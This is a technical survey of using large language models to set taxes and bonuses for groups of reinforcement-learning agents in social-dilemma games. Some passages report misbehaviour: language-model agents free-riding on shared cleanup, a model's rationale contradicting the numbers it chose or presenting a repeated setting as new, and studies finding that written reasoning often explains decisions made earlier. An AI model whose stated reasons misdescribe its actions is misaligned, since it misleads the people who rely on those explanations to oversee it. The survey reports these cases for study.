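# Large language models as reward designers for multi-agent reinforcement learning

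## Reward design for a population of learning agents

Reinforcement learning trains a program, the agent, by trial and error. At each step the agent observes its surroundings, acts, and receives a numerical reward. Its policy is the rule that turns observations into actions. Training adjusts the policy to maximize the total reward over an episode (one run of the task), usually with later rewards counting a little less than earlier ones. Someone has to decide what earns a reward and how much, and a recent line of research gives that job to a large language model. The model proposes rewards for a whole group of agents, the group trains under them, and the model then uses a summary of the results to propose new rewards.

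The designer is whatever sets the rewards from outside, whether a person, an algorithm or a language model. The agents are the learners that train under those rewards.

A single agent learns against fixed rules. When several agents learn at once, each one's best policy depends on what the others do, and the others keep changing. Researchers often treat the other agents as part of the environment. Garrido-Merchán explains in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) that this shortcut is correct while the others' policies stay fixed but fails once they are learning too. Designers therefore can't simply predict the group's behaviour from the rewards. A new bonus changes what one agent does, which changes which actions earn its neighbours the most reward, and their responses change the first agent's best policy in turn. Designers usually find out what behaviour results by training the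 agents.

### The orchard problem

Much of the work on self-interested agents concerns social dilemmas, where each agent gains by acting selfishly but all lose when everyone does. In *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, Willis, Du and colleagues (2025) give three conditions for a social dilemma. First, the group does better whenever one more agent cooperates. Second, each agent does better by defecting in some circumstances. Third, every agent prefers everyone cooperating to everyone defecting.

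Commons Harvest is the standard example. Seven agents move around a grid with several patches of apples and get a reward of 1 for each apple they eat. Apples regrow only if other apples are nearby. *Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022), the collection of test environments from which most later versions derive, sets the probability that an empty spot regrows its apple at 0.025 per step if three or more apples are within a distance of two, 0.005 if there are two, 0.001 if there is one, and 0 if there are none. At a probability of 0.001, regrowth takes 1,000 steps on average. An agent alone in the orchard has no reason to eat the last apple of a patch, except near the end of the episode, but when other agents are present, they may take any apple it leaves.

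Willis and colleagues added agents to a shared orchard one at a time. A single agent collected the most. Groups of two to four kept the orchard going in all five training runs. With five to seven agents, the harvest collapsed because the agents quickly ate all the apples and none grew back. An agent that picks an apple keeps all of it, but the whole group shares the cost of slower regrowth, so each agent bears less of the damage it causes as the group grows.

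The same experiment shows that changing the rewards can repair the damage. Willis and colleagues kept the orchard and the learning algorithm the same, but made each agent keep a fraction s of its own reward and split the rest equally among the others. As they lowered s in stages, the group's total reward averaged 208 at s = 0.46, 295 at s = 0.33 and 540 at s = 0.29.

Giving every agent the group's average reward removes the conflict of interest, but it also makes it harder for an agent to tell which rewards its own actions produced. Willis and colleagues suspect this is why the intermediate setting did better than full sharing when they trained groups that had not first gone through the selfish stage.

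The same trouble can appear when the agents are language models rather than small neural networks. *OpenSocialJax* (2026) reports tests of current language models as agents. Claude Opus 5.5 kept doing its share of a communal cleaning job, while GPT-6-Sol and several others cleaned less in later trials and earned less. One agent wrote in its notes, "I can rely on other agents' cleanup while focusing on harvesting." No model kept the orchard alive for a full trial.

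### Three environments and their rules

*Large Legislative Models* (Gasztowtt, Smith and colleagues, 2024) is the main study of language models as designers for self-interested agents. In each of its three environments, the designer sets a short list of numerical incentive parameters.

In Harvest (their name for the open version of Commons Harvest), the numbers are three tax rates between 0 and 1. The rate that applies to an apple depends on how many apples the agent has picked in the past 10 steps of a 1,000-step episode, so fast pickers can face a higher rate. The environment shares all the tax equally among the seven agents. Equal sharing weakens the tax, because even at a rate of 100% an agent that picks an apple gets a seventh of it back. Gasztowtt and colleagues therefore multiplied every tax by four, which lets the designer push the reward for an apple below zero. For example, if the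 upper two rates are 1 and about half the agents have just picked an apple while in those brackets, each of those agents earns 1, pays 4, and gets about 2 back, for a net reward of about −1.

Clean Up also has seven agents collecting apples, but here the danger is that they neglect the river. Pollution builds up in it at a constant rate, and the dirtier the river, the slower the apples grow. An agent has to leave the apple patch to clean. In the version Gasztowtt and colleagues used, an apple adds only 0.1 to an agent's reward and a cleaning action subtracts 1, so agents without bonuses stay in the patch even after the apples have stopped growing. The designer sets separate bonuses for harvesting, cleaning and doing anything else, each between 0 and 3 in the prompts. Rewards vary between versions of the game (Willis and colleagues gave 1 per apple), so scores from different papers are not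 directly comparable.

The Contextual Escape Room is much smaller. At each of five steps, five agents each choose to go to one of three levers, a door, or the start. One lever, drawn at random, is active for the episode. If two agents are at the active lever, the door opens and every agent at the door receives 10. Any other move carries a penalty of 1, but staying put while the door is closed carries none. The group earns the most, 3 × 10 − 2 = 28 per step, by keeping two agents at the lever and three at the door. A selfish agent has no incentive to be one of the two at the lever. The designer knows which lever is active and attaches a bonus between 0 and 5 to each of the five places.

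### The two-level problem

All three environments have the same structure. The designer commits to a proposal, written φ: here, one setting of the tax rates or bonuses. The agents then train under φ and arrive at a joint response π, one policy for each agent. Finally the designer receives a payoff u₀(φ, π), the score by which it judges the proposal. Gasztowtt and colleagues define the best proposal as

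φ∗ ∈ argmax over φ ∈ Φ of E[ u₀(φ, π) ], with π drawn from ℰ(φ).

Φ is the set of allowed proposals, and ℰ(φ) is the set of stable outcomes that the agents' training can reach under φ. The E in front of the bracket is an average over these outcomes, since the same taxes can lead to different behavior in different runs. A program solves this with two nested loops. The inner loop trains the agents under one proposal, and the outer loop uses the payoff to pick the next proposal.

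Economists call this kind of solution a Stackelberg equilibrium. A leader commits to a move, and the followers see it and choose their best response. The leader knows how they would respond to each possible move and picks the one that gives it the best result. Committing first can help the leader, as a small game from Garrido-Merchán shows. The leader has two actions, and the first gives it one point more than the second, whatever the follower does. If both sides choose at the same time, the leader takes the first action, the follower plays its best response, and the leader gets 2 points. If the leader instead publicly commits to the second action, the follower's best response changes and the leader gets 3. A tax works in much the same way, because its usefulness depends on how those taxed respond.

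The definition assumes that the agents respond as well as they can, which real training only approximates. Gasztowtt and colleagues reset the agents to the same pretrained starting point before each proposal, then gave them 5 episodes to adapt in Harvest and 20 in Clean Up. They chose the smallest numbers of episodes at which untaxed or unpaid agents showed the expected selfish behaviour.

Learning agents can also miss behavior that would earn them more. In a third environment that Willis and colleagues studied, agents ate almost only the "selfish" kind of mushroom, although each would have earned more by switching to the kind that also fed the others. They learned to eat that kind only when the researchers started with one agent and added the rest gradually. Whether a proposal works therefore depends on the learning algorithm and the amount of training, and a group that looks greedy may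 just have learned badly.

### What the designer wants and what the agents earn

The payoff and the agents' rewards are different quantities, and much of the subject depends on distinguishing them. They compare as follows in the experiments of Gasztowtt and colleagues.

| Environment | What each agent trains on | Designer's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Harvest | Apples picked, minus tax, plus an equal share of all tax | Average apples per agent over the episode |
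| Clean Up | 0.1, −1 or 0, plus the bonus for that action | Average apples per agent over the episode |
| Contextual Escape Room | 10, −1 or 0, plus the bonus for that place | The group's total reward per step, without the bonuses |

The designer cannot raise its payoff in any of these just by handing out money. In Harvest the taxes and refunds cancel, so the average is the same before and after tax. In the other two the payoff excludes the bonuses, so they also cost the designer nothing.

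In Clean Up, the designer's score counts apples but leaves out the cost of cleaning. In an example from Gasztowtt and colleagues' prompts, the designer's first attempt led to about 101 cleaning actions in total and 17 apples per agent, and its third to about 150 cleaning actions and 22 apples per agent. The third attempt is clearly better by that score. In the game's own rewards, before bonuses, the group gained 3.5 from the 35 extra apples and lost 49 from the 49 extra cleaning actions. The extra cleaning counts as cooperation under the designer's score, but it would be a loss if the common good were the sum of the original rewards, as in the definition Willis and colleagues use.

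The general form of this separation is the reward design problem. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), a comparison of methods for single agents, traces it to a 2009 paper by Satinder Singh, Richard Lewis and Andrew Barto and writes it as

R∗ ∈ argmax over R ∈ ℛ of E[ F(A(R)) ].

R is a candidate reward function and ℛ is the set of candidates under consideration. A, the learning procedure in a given environment, takes a reward function and returns a trained policy. F, the fitness, scores that policy by what the designer cares about. E again averages over the randomness in training, and R∗ is a reward function whose trained policies score best on average. For a robot hand, R might add up points for moving close to an object, touching it and lifting it, while F measures how reliably the trained hand picks the object up. For a group of agents, A returns one policy per agent,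 and the formula becomes the two-level problem with R in place of φ and F in place of u₀.

Singh et al. argued that the best reward R need not equal the designer's objective F. In the orchard, for example, the designer wants a high average harvest, but using the average harvest as each agent's reward was not the best way to get it.

### Three jobs for a language model

In this scheme, a language model can set incentive parameters, as in the work of Gasztowtt and colleagues, where the form of the reward is fixed beforehand and the model chooses only a few numbers. It can also write a reward program, which is executable code that computes each agent's reward from what happened in a step. Eureka, a 2024 system for single robots, popularized this approach.

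Reward programs matter most for cooperating teams, whose members already share one reward and so have no conflicting interests. The shared reward may be so rare that the agents never find it. Agapiou and colleagues trained agents on a cooking game of this sort in *Melting Pot 2.0* without any shaping reward (an intermediate reward for partial progress). They reported very low scores, because the agents had to discover the whole recipe together before receiving any reward. One class of shaping rewards, potential-based shaping, provably leaves the best behaviour unchanged.

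The oldest of the three jobs is to act as the judge. In *Reward Design with Language Models*, Kwon, Xie and colleagues (2023) used GPT-3 to judge episodes during training. Their prompt contained a description of the task, the user's aim (given as a few examples or a short definition), a text account of the finished episode, and a question about whether the agent had done what the user wanted. A small parser converted the yes or no answer into a reward of 1 or 0. GPT-3 scored the episode's outcome, not each step.

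In a bargaining game over books, hats and balls, Kwon and colleagues used a language model's judgements as rewards to train agents to negotiate in styles such as "stubborn" or "competitive". The agents met the intended style 80% of the time, against 84% for agents trained on the true definition and 33% for agents whose reward came from a conventional classifier given the same three examples. This method is convenient when an aim is hard to put into a formula. However, every reward requires a fresh judgement by the model, and the user writes the instructions once, before training, with no step for revising them in light of the results. In the two-level problem, the designer fixes a rule, does not intervene while the agents train, and revises the rule afterwards. The other two jobs, setting numbers and writing code, have that form and are the subject from here on.

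In-context learning lets a language model improve its proposals without further training. The model's weights, the numbers set during training, stay the same, but changing the prompt changes its answers. Even a little text can have a strong effect. In a game about splitting a sum of money, Kwon and colleagues gave GPT-3 one example of an acceptable or unacceptable offer and a short explanation, and it then judged new offers with high accuracy. Without the explanation, accuracy fell by about 32 percentage points on average.

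Gasztowtt and colleagues use the same ability in the outer loop. After each round, they add the proposal, its payoff and a few observations to the prompt, and the model responds with its next proposal. Earlier learned planners, such as the AI Economist, a neural network that sets taxes, have to update their weights to learn from each result. The language model can use a result as soon as it is added to the prompt, but only while it remains there. Prompts will presumably grow as environments become more complex, and Gasztowtt and colleagues note that the limit on how much text a model can read at once may be an obstacle.

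## Hand-tuned rewards, bandits and learned planners

People and simpler algorithms designed rewards before language models did. In most projects, a researcher tunes the rewards by hand. Some projects use a search algorithm that tries settings from a grid, and others train a second neural network, called a planner, to set the incentives.

### Tuning by hand

When rewards are tuned by hand, the researcher acts as the outer loop, listing events that seem to deserve a reward, giving each a weight, training the agents, watching what they do and adjusting the weights. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021), a review of reinforcement learning for self-driving cars, reports that all eight teams that explained their reward design process when asked had used some version of this trial and error. Only one of the ten papers it reviews gave its full reward function, discount factor, ending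 conditions and time step, so even a good hand-tuned reward can be hard for others to reuse.

A person can watch a recording and notice a problem that the score doesn't reflect. But each round of tuning takes their time and a training run, and bonuses can cause unwanted behaviour that is hard to foresee. In 1998, Randløv and Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a bicycle towards a goal and added a bonus that looked sensible, but the agent rode in a loop, collecting the bonus repeatedly.

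### Potential-based shaping

Ng, Harada and Russell found a form of bonus that avoids this problem, in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (1999):

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Here s and s′ are the states before and after a step, and γ is the discount factor, the number (usually just below 1) that multiplies a reward for each step of delay. Φ, the potential, can be any function that gives each state a number, such as how close the bicycle is to the goal. The agent earns a bonus for reaching a state with a higher potential and pays it back when it returns. Over an episode of T steps the intermediate terms cancel, and the discounted bonuses add up to

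γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

If the potential is zero wherever an episode can end, only −Φ(s₀) remains. The agent can't influence the starting state s₀, so this term shifts every policy's total by the same amount and doesn't change which policy is best. Ng et al. also proved that, without further assumptions about the environment, a bonus of any other form may make a worse policy look optimal.

With several agents there may be no single best policy to preserve, so researchers look at Nash equilibria, sets of policies in which no agent can do better by changing its policy while the others keep theirs. In *Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems*, Devlin and Kudenko (2011) proved that potential-based bonuses leave these equilibria unchanged, however many agents receive them. The proof uses the same cancellation, since the bonus shifts all of an agent's options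 equally if the other agents' policies stay fixed. In *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games*, Lu, Schwartz and Givigi (2014) allowed each agent its own potential and added the converse, that any other form of bonus may change the equilibria of some game.

The guarantee covers only which equilibria exist, so shaping may still change which one the agents reach. Devlin and Kudenko showed this in a small two-agent game. The first agent's opening move leads either to a safe branch worth 9 or to a risky one, where the agents get 10 if they choose the same action and −10 if they don't. Without shaping, the agents learned to coordinate on the 10 about 72% of the time. With a potential that rose along the path to coordination, they always coordinated. With a potential that rose towards the mismatch, they never did, and settled for the safe 9, which is also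 an equilibrium. With bonuses that were not based on a potential, including 30 for reaching the mismatch, the agents learned to mismatch, since 30 − 10 is more than 10.

Devlin and Kudenko also explain why a seemingly harmless potential can have such a large effect. For Q-learning, a common algorithm that keeps estimates of each action's value, adding a potential-based bonus is equivalent to starting those estimates at Φ(s). The potential is a first guess about which states are good. A bad guess only slows down a single Q-learner, which still finds the best policy eventually. In a group, it changes what every agent experiences early on, so the agents can settle on different policies.

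Most bonuses that people write lack the guarantee because they reward events. A cooking agent that earns 3 points for picking up a dish can put it down and pick it up again for another 3, whereas a potential-based bonus would subtract those points when the agent put the dish down. The designer also has to use the learner's discount factor and handle the end of the episode correctly. Most of the self-driving papers left out these details, among others.

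*Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) describes two workarounds. An earlier method converts an ordinary bonus into potential-based form, and another, called PIES, shrinks the bonus to zero over the course of training. *MARS-RA* (2026), a method for dividing credit among cooperating agents, uses contribution scores as the potential. The scores change as the agents learn, which is allowed because Devlin and Kudenko extended their original proof to potentials that vary over time.

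When agents are self-interested, though, the designer often needs to change the equilibria that the guarantee preserves. If overharvesting is an equilibrium in the orchard, it remains one under any potential-based bonus. Taxes on apples are meant to change the equilibria, so the designer has to give up the guarantee and test each proposal by training agents under it.

### Bandits

Bandit algorithms automate this testing. The name comes from slot machines. A gambler faces several machines with unknown payouts and has to divide the coins between trying new ones and playing the best one so far. Here each machine, or arm, is one complete setting of the incentive parameters. To pull an arm, the program trains the agents under that setting and records the payoff.

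Bandits of this kind need a finite list of arms, so the designer has to divide each range into steps. Gasztowtt and colleagues gave each of the three tax rates in Harvest 21 possible values, in steps of 0.05. That makes 21³ = 9,261 arms, and a fourth tax rate would make 194,481. They used a coarser grid for two of their three bandit algorithms, after checking that it still contained the best arms.

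| Environment | Arms for ε-greedy | Arms for UCB and Thompson sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Harvest | 21³ = 9,261 | 11³ = 1,331 |
| Clean Up | 21³ = 9,261 | 11³ = 1,331 |
| Contextual Escape Room, for each lever | 6⁵ = 7,776 | 3⁵ = 243 |

The three algorithms differ in how they decide when to try something new.

ε-greedy usually pulls the arm with the highest average payoff so far. With a small probability ε it pulls a random arm instead. Gasztowtt and colleagues tried values of 0.1 and 0.2 for ε.

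UCB, short for upper confidence bound, adds a bonus for uncertainty to each arm's average. In its usual form it pulls the arm with the highest value of

x̄ₐ + c√(ln t / nₐ),

where x̄ₐ is the average payoff of arm a, nₐ is how often the algorithm has pulled it, t is the total number of pulls, and c sets how much uncertainty counts. An arm that has had few pulls gets a large bonus. By convention the algorithm starts by pulling every arm once.

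Thompson sampling keeps a probability distribution over each arm's average payoff. Before each pull, it draws one random value from every distribution and picks the arm with the highest draw. Poorly known arms have wide distributions, so it sometimes picks them. Gasztowtt and colleagues started with very wide distributions, so the algorithm's early pulls covered a large share of the arms.

Each pull in Harvest took five episodes for the agents to adapt and one to measure the payoff, so UCB needed 7,986 episodes for a first pass through its 1,331 arms. On the finer grid it would have needed 55,566. In several environments, UCB's payoff jumped at the end of this first pass, when it could start using what it had found.

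These bandits also estimate the value of each arm separately. A result for tax rates of 0.10, 0.30 and 0.50 doesn't change the estimate for 0.10, 0.30 and 0.55, although the agents will probably behave much the same under both. In Clean Up, agents behave sensibly only if the bonus for "other actions" is close to zero, so most of the arms are bad for the same reason. A person would see this after a few trials, but a bandit has to test the bad values again with each combination of the other two bonuses. It uses only the payoff and, in the Contextual Escape Room, which lever is active.

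### The AI Economist

The AI Economist replaces the list of arms with a neural network. Stephan Zheng and colleagues built it for Gather-Trade-Build, a simulated economy in which agents collect wood and stone, trade them, and build houses for income. As Gasztowtt and colleagues describe it, the planner network observes what the agents own and how the market is behaving, then sets a tax rate for each of seven income brackets. It does this ten times per episode, and its reward is the change in social welfare from one step to the next.

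Reinforcement learning trains the planner just as it trains the agents. The planner samples tax rates, sees how welfare develops, and makes rates more likely if the result was better than expected. If both sides started from scratch, the planner would be judging its taxes by the behaviour of agents that hadn't yet learned to work. The training therefore has three phases:

1. The agents learn in a free market without a planner.
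2. The agents learn under nearly random tax rates, so that they can respond to many different taxes.
3. The planner and the agents learn together.

In the two-level problem, the first two phases prepare agents to respond quickly to whatever taxes they face, and the third searches for good taxes.

For their own environments, Gasztowtt and colleagues had the planner choose incentives once per episode and rewarded it with the welfare of the whole episode. In Clean Up, the bandit has 9,261 arms, one for each combination of incentive values. The planner's network instead has a separate output for each of the three incentives, with 22 options each (21 values and "no change"). With separate outputs, the planner could learn to set the bonus for "other actions" near zero without trying each combination, and it did so quickly.

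It still learns slowly overall, because each episode gives it only one number for adjusting thousands of weights. The simple ε-greedy bandit did as well or better in two of the three environments. The AI Economist also treats the agents' learning as a black box, so its planner is one more learner in a system where everyone is already adapting to everyone else. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2022) argue in *Adaptive Incentive Design with Multi-Agent Meta-Gradient Reinforcement Learning* that this makes an unstable learning problem worse, and that it is why the method depends on phased training and gradually introduced taxes, which are hard to tune.

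### Differentiating through the agents' learning

Yang and colleagues' alternative, MetaGrad, uses the agents' learning rule instead of treating the agents as a black box. Agents that learn by gradient methods update their policies with a formula that includes the incentives, since these are part of the reward. The designer can therefore calculate how a slightly different incentive would have changed what the agents learned.

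Let η stand for the weights of the network that sets the incentives and θᵢ for the weights of agent i's policy. The agents play an episode under the current incentives and each takes a learning step (or several):

θ̂ᵢ(η) = θᵢ + Δθᵢ(η), where Δθᵢ(η) ∝ ∇_θᵢ Jᵢ(θᵢ; η).

Jᵢ is the total reward agent i expects, including incentives, and the gradient ∇ gives the direction in which a small change in the weights raises it fastest. The agents then play a second episode with their updated policies, and the designer measures its payoff J₀ there. It adjusts its own weights by

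η ← η + β [ Σᵢ (∇_η θ̂ᵢ)ᵀ ∇_θ̂ᵢ J₀ − ∇_η ψ ],

where β is the size of the step and ψ is the cost of the incentives. Each term in the sum multiplies two effects: how a change in the incentives would alter what agent i has just learned, and how that alteration would affect the designer's payoff. The method needs rewards that vary smoothly with the incentives. Yang and colleagues point out that this holds for simple bonuses and also for taxes with brackets.

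They report that MetaGrad reached the outcomes known to be best on standard benchmarks and achieved higher social welfare in Gather-Trade-Build than the previous best method. Gasztowtt and colleagues had much less success with it in their environments, and their account of what went wrong shows where the method is fragile.

In Clean Up, the network's initial outputs were in the middle of the allowed range, so each of the three bonuses started at about 1.5. An agent initially got 1.6 for picking an apple, 0.5 for cleaning and 1.5 for doing anything else. At most learning rates, the bonus for other actions fell too slowly and the agents froze. Once they had stopped collecting apples, small changes in the incentives no longer visibly changed what they learned, so the product in the update formula carried almost no information. The incentives then fluctuated slightly but never recovered. Learning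 rates large enough to prevent the freeze made training unstable.

MetaGrad also failed in the Contextual Escape Room, where it raised the bonuses for the correct lever and the door to the maximum together. With equal bonuses, standing at the door earns at least as much reward as pulling the lever, so no agent had a reason to pull it and the door stayed shut. Yang and colleagues had avoided this in their original Escape Room by penalizing the designer for every bonus it gave, which is the ψ in the formula. When Gasztowtt and colleagues removed the penalty from the original Escape Room, MetaGrad failed there too. Adding a penalty to their contextual version helped as long as the same lever was always active. When the active lever varied, all the bonuses fell to zero before the network had learned to track which lever was active.

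MetaGrad may struggle partly because it can account for only a little of the agents' learning. Calculating gradients through many learning steps takes a lot of memory, and the signal weakens along the way. Gasztowtt and colleagues therefore gave MetaGrad one episode of adaptation per proposal and did not reset the agents, while the other methods had the full adaptation period. As a result, MetaGrad's updates reflect the agents' next learning step, which can differ from the behavior they would eventually learn.

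### Planners without observations

Both planner networks take observations as input, but Gasztowtt and colleagues found that performance did not drop when they removed this input in two tests. In Gather-Trade-Build, they kept the AI Economist's network but replaced all its observations with a fixed list of ones, and they ran the test with 3 random seeds (independent training runs). In the original Escape Room, they removed MetaGrad's network and learned the incentives directly as a few adjustable numbers, with a higher learning rate to suit the smaller number of parameters. They ran this test with 10 seeds.

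A network that always receives the same input can't adapt its taxes to the state of the economy. Fixed incentives were therefore enough to match the published planners in these environments, and searching over thousands of network weights was an indirect way to find a handful of numbers. This is the main reason Gasztowtt and colleagues had their language model propose the numbers directly.

They also conclude that the best tax rates in these environments can be fixed, which is slightly stronger than the evidence supports. A planner that made better use of its observations might still beat any fixed tax, and three runs in a noisy economy could be too few to detect a modest difference. The result also depends on the environment. In the Contextual Escape Room, the right bonus depends on which lever is active, so any designer has to know which one is.

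Oin, Zou and Wang (2026), in *Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games*, found a case where a trained planner did better than two simple fixed rules. Agents on a network cooperate by contributing to pools they share with their neighbours, and the designer decides how to divide each pool. With equal shares, cooperation falls to almost nothing. Shares in proportion to contributions keep about half the agents cooperating but lead to high inequality, with a Gini coefficient of about 0.65 (0 is perfect equality). The trained planner brought cooperation close to 100% with a Gini coefficient of about 0.3.

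The researchers then studied the planner's behaviour and wrote a much simpler rule, which mixes equal and proportional shares according to how many neighbours an agent has. The rule performed almost as well as the planner. Incentives in this game did have to depend on circumstances, but a short formula could describe how, and the planner network was useful mainly for finding that formula.

### Planners that model the population

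All these methods learn from real trials, and every trial requires the agents to play and usually to train. *Social World Model-Augmented Mechanism Design Policy Learning* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) introduces SWM-AP, a method that reduces the number of real trials by having the planner learn a model of the population and train on it.

In the model, each agent has hidden traits, such as a skill or a preference, that shape how it responds to incentives. After each real episode, one network infers these traits from the full record. Another uses them to predict what the population will do next under a given policy. The planner then trains on a mixture of real episodes and episodes generated by the model. Because the planner must act before a real episode ends, a third network is trained to estimate the traits from the part of the episode seen so far.

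Zhang and colleagues tested SWM-AP on placing facilities on a map, assigning agents to teams, and setting taxes in Gather-Trade-Build. In the first two tasks, it needed fewer training steps than the other reinforcement-learning methods and reached a higher final reward. In the tax task, it matched the productivity of a planner without a model and produced more equal incomes.

Their mathematical argument for learning the traits and the model together assumes that each agent's traits and policy stay fixed. That assumption fits the facility task, where the agents follow set rules. The four agents in the tax task kept learning, so only the experiment supports the method there. The researchers also say very large populations remain an unsolved problem, and the inferred traits can be hard to interpret.

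### Guarantees and what they assume

None of the planners so far comes with a proof that it will find good incentives, but control theorists have recently supplied such proofs for a more restricted problem. In *A No-Regret Framework for Adaptive Incentive Design*, Vasileiou, Zhang and Zhang (2026) consider a designer that knows what it wants each agent to do but not the agents' private costs. Each agent picks a number xᵢ, such as how much electricity to use, and tries to minimize its own cost ℓᵢ(x) plus a payment to the designer (or minus a subsidy).

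If the designer knew the costs, the solution would be simple. It would charge agent i a price per unit of

pᵢ∗ = −∂ℓᵢ/∂xᵢ, measured at the desired outcome.

Suppose one more unit would reduce the agent's reward by 2 at that point. The price is then −2, a subsidy of 2 per unit, so the agent no longer gains by doing slightly more or less.

The designer doesn't know the costs, so it has to estimate them from how the agents respond to different prices. The algorithm tracks how much information it has collected. When it has too little, it sets random prices to learn more. Otherwise it sets the price that its current estimates imply, without updating them. Regret measures the loss from not knowing the costs. It is the sum over all rounds of the squared gap between the actual social cost and the best possible one. Vasileiou and colleagues prove that after t rounds the regret grows no faster than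 √t · log t, so the average regret per round shrinks towards zero.

The proof relies on several assumptions:

- The agents' actions are continuous quantities within fixed limits.
- Their costs curve in a way that guarantees exactly one equilibrium for any prices the designer sets.
- The agents play that equilibrium in every round.
- The slope of each agent's cost is a polynomial whose degree the designer knows.
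- The designer knows the social cost function and the outcome that minimizes it.

Even then, with seven agents and polynomials of degree three, the designer has 120 unknown coefficients to estimate for each agent. Vasileiou and colleagues also cover agents whose responses are noisy, as long as the noise is bounded and the designer can repeat a price three times while gathering information.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Incentive Design for Linear-Quadratic Dynamic Games*, extend the approach to situations where today's actions affect tomorrow's conditions, as with pollution that crosses borders. They prove that average regret vanishes and that taxes and subsidies balance out on average in the long run. Their proofs assume that the designer knows exactly how conditions change in response to the agents' actions, that these changes are linear and the costs quadratic, and, again,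 that there is a single equilibrium, which the agents play.

Harvest doesn't meet these conditions. Its agents choose from discrete actions such as turning and stepping forward, the same taxes can produce different outcomes in different runs, and the agents are still learning when the designer measures the result. The designer wants a large harvest but doesn't know in advance which pattern of picking would yield one.

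## What the prompt tells the language model

A language model has no such guarantees, but unlike a bandit or a planner network, it can use a written description of the problem. Gasztowtt and colleagues put this description at the start of the prompt. They tested two small commercial models from 2024, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini and Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash. They ran both at a temperature of 0.01, where a model almost always picks the most likely next word, so the same prompt usually produces nearly the same reply.

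### Context, history and query

The prompt has three parts: a context that describes the environment and the goal, a history of earlier proposals and their results, and a query for the next proposal in a fixed format.

In Harvest, the context explains that agents are rewarded for apples, that this reward is taxed and that the tax is shared equally. It also states that the goal is to maximize average return. For each past attempt, the history lists the three tax rates and the approximate number of apples per agent, sometimes with a note that apples remained at the end of the episode. The query is for three tax rates between 0 and 1.

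The printed prompts don't explain how fast an agent has to pick to enter a higher tax bracket, or that the environment multiplies every tax by four. Without the multiplier, the rates are misleading. An agent that picks an apple at tax rate R pays 4R and gets a seventh of that back, so the apple changes its reward by

1 − 4R + 4R/7 = 1 − 24R/7,

which is negative once R is above 7/24, or about 0.29. Going by the prompt, a 30% tax leaves an agent most of the reward for an apple. In fact, it makes picking the apple slightly worse than leaving it. The model can learn this only from the history.

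The Clean Up context describes the polluted river and states the reward for each kind of action, including the bonus. The history lists the number of cleaning actions, the number of apples that grew back and the harvest per agent. The query allows bonuses of up to 3, as do the other methods' grids, but the paper's formal definition caps them at 2.

In the Escape Room, the history lists the bonuses, the lever with a light above it, the average number of agents at each place, whether the door opened, and the group's reward per step. The query contains the lever that is lit now and a request for five numbers between 0 and 5. Neither model's prompt explains that the light marks the active lever, or that two agents have to stand there to open the door.

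The prompts set an answer format that lets a program find the numbers and pass them to the environment. GPT-4o mini had to write its numbers in square brackets between dollar signs, while Gemini 1.5 Flash had to put its Harvest rates after the words "FINAL RATES". The models also had to write a rationale before the numbers. A language model writes its reply piece by piece, and each piece depends on the text before it, so the rationale can influence the numbers.

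### A worked example from Harvest

One of the printed prompts for GPT-4o mini contains five past attempts. The last row of the table shows its reply.

| Attempt | Tax rates | Apples per agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10, 0.30, 0.50 | about 50 |
| 2 | 0.30, 0.50, 0.70 | about 9 |
| 3 | 0.20, 0.40, 0.60 | about 39 |
| 4 | 0.15, 0.35, 0.55 | about 49 |
| 5 | 0.12, 0.32, 0.52 | about 35 |
| Reply | 0.10, 0.30, 0.50 | |

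In attempt 2, even the lowest rate was above 0.29, and the agents left apples on the ground. The low result in attempt 5 is probably noise, because each of its rates lies between the corresponding rates in attempts 1 and 4, which did much better. The rates in every attempt are 0.2 apart, so the model varied only one number.

In its reply, GPT-4o mini reviewed attempts 1 to 4, skipped attempt 5, and concluded that lower taxes work better. It then recommended taxes slightly higher than in attempt 1, slightly lower than in attempt 5, and higher than in attempt 2. No set of rates can meet the last two conditions, because every rate in attempt 2 is higher than the matching rate in attempt 5. Its final answer copied the rates from attempt 1 exactly, without the recommended increase.

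Repeating attempt 1 is defensible, because it had the best result so far and a repeat would help show how much of that was luck. But the reply presented the rates as a new setting to test and didn't mention noise.

The other printed replies are mixed. In Clean Up, Gemini 1.5 Flash had been given harvests of 17, 17 and 19 apples per agent. It wrote that the smaller harvesting bonus in the third attempt had led to a lower harvest, although 19 was the highest of the three. It still sensibly proposed raising the cleaning bonus from 1.0 to 1.5. In the Escape Room, GPT-4o mini correctly set the door's bonus to zero, but its stated reason was that the door had not been a focus of earlier episodes. Zero is correct because an open door already gives a reward of 10. In Harvest, Gemini's rationale did match its answer. It wrote that it would try slightly lower taxes than in its better attempt, and it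 lowered all three rates by 0.05.

### Can the rationale explain the choice?

These examples show that a model can choose reasonable numbers and give bad reasons for them. In *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, Wang (2026) studied this problem by having language models play simulated poker, where a program can check each step. In the main test, Claude Haiku 4.5 had to write down its estimated share of the pot, the share it needed to justify a call, the rule for deciding, and its decision. In one case it estimated 42% against a required 16.7%, restated a rule under which it should raise, and then called.

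Wang found that Haiku failed to carry out its stated decision in only 0.7% of cases. But in about a third of the errors that Wang could classify, Haiku's estimates were sound and its decision contradicted its own rule. For DeepSeek-Reasoner, a model trained to reason at length, the share was 8%. Of Haiku's contradictions, 99.5% were on the cautious side. Telling it to apply the rule mechanically cut the contradictions from 13.9% to 6.8% of decisions.

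In the tax task, the environment uses exactly the numbers the model writes, so the contradictions also arise between the reasoning and the numbers. A researcher could catch many of them by having the model write whether each rate should be higher or lower than in a named attempt, then using a program to check the numbers against what it wrote.

Even a consistent rationale might not describe how the model reached its answer. Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, interrupted models at each step of their reasoning and made them answer immediately. With Qwen3-4B, a small open model, the answer changed during the reasoning for only 32% of questions. After the last change, the model wrote another 760 tokens (words or parts of words) on average. Much of the written reasoning may therefore explain a decision the model has already made. The tasks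 had short answers, such as a multiple-choice letter or a search query, so the proportions could differ for tax rates.

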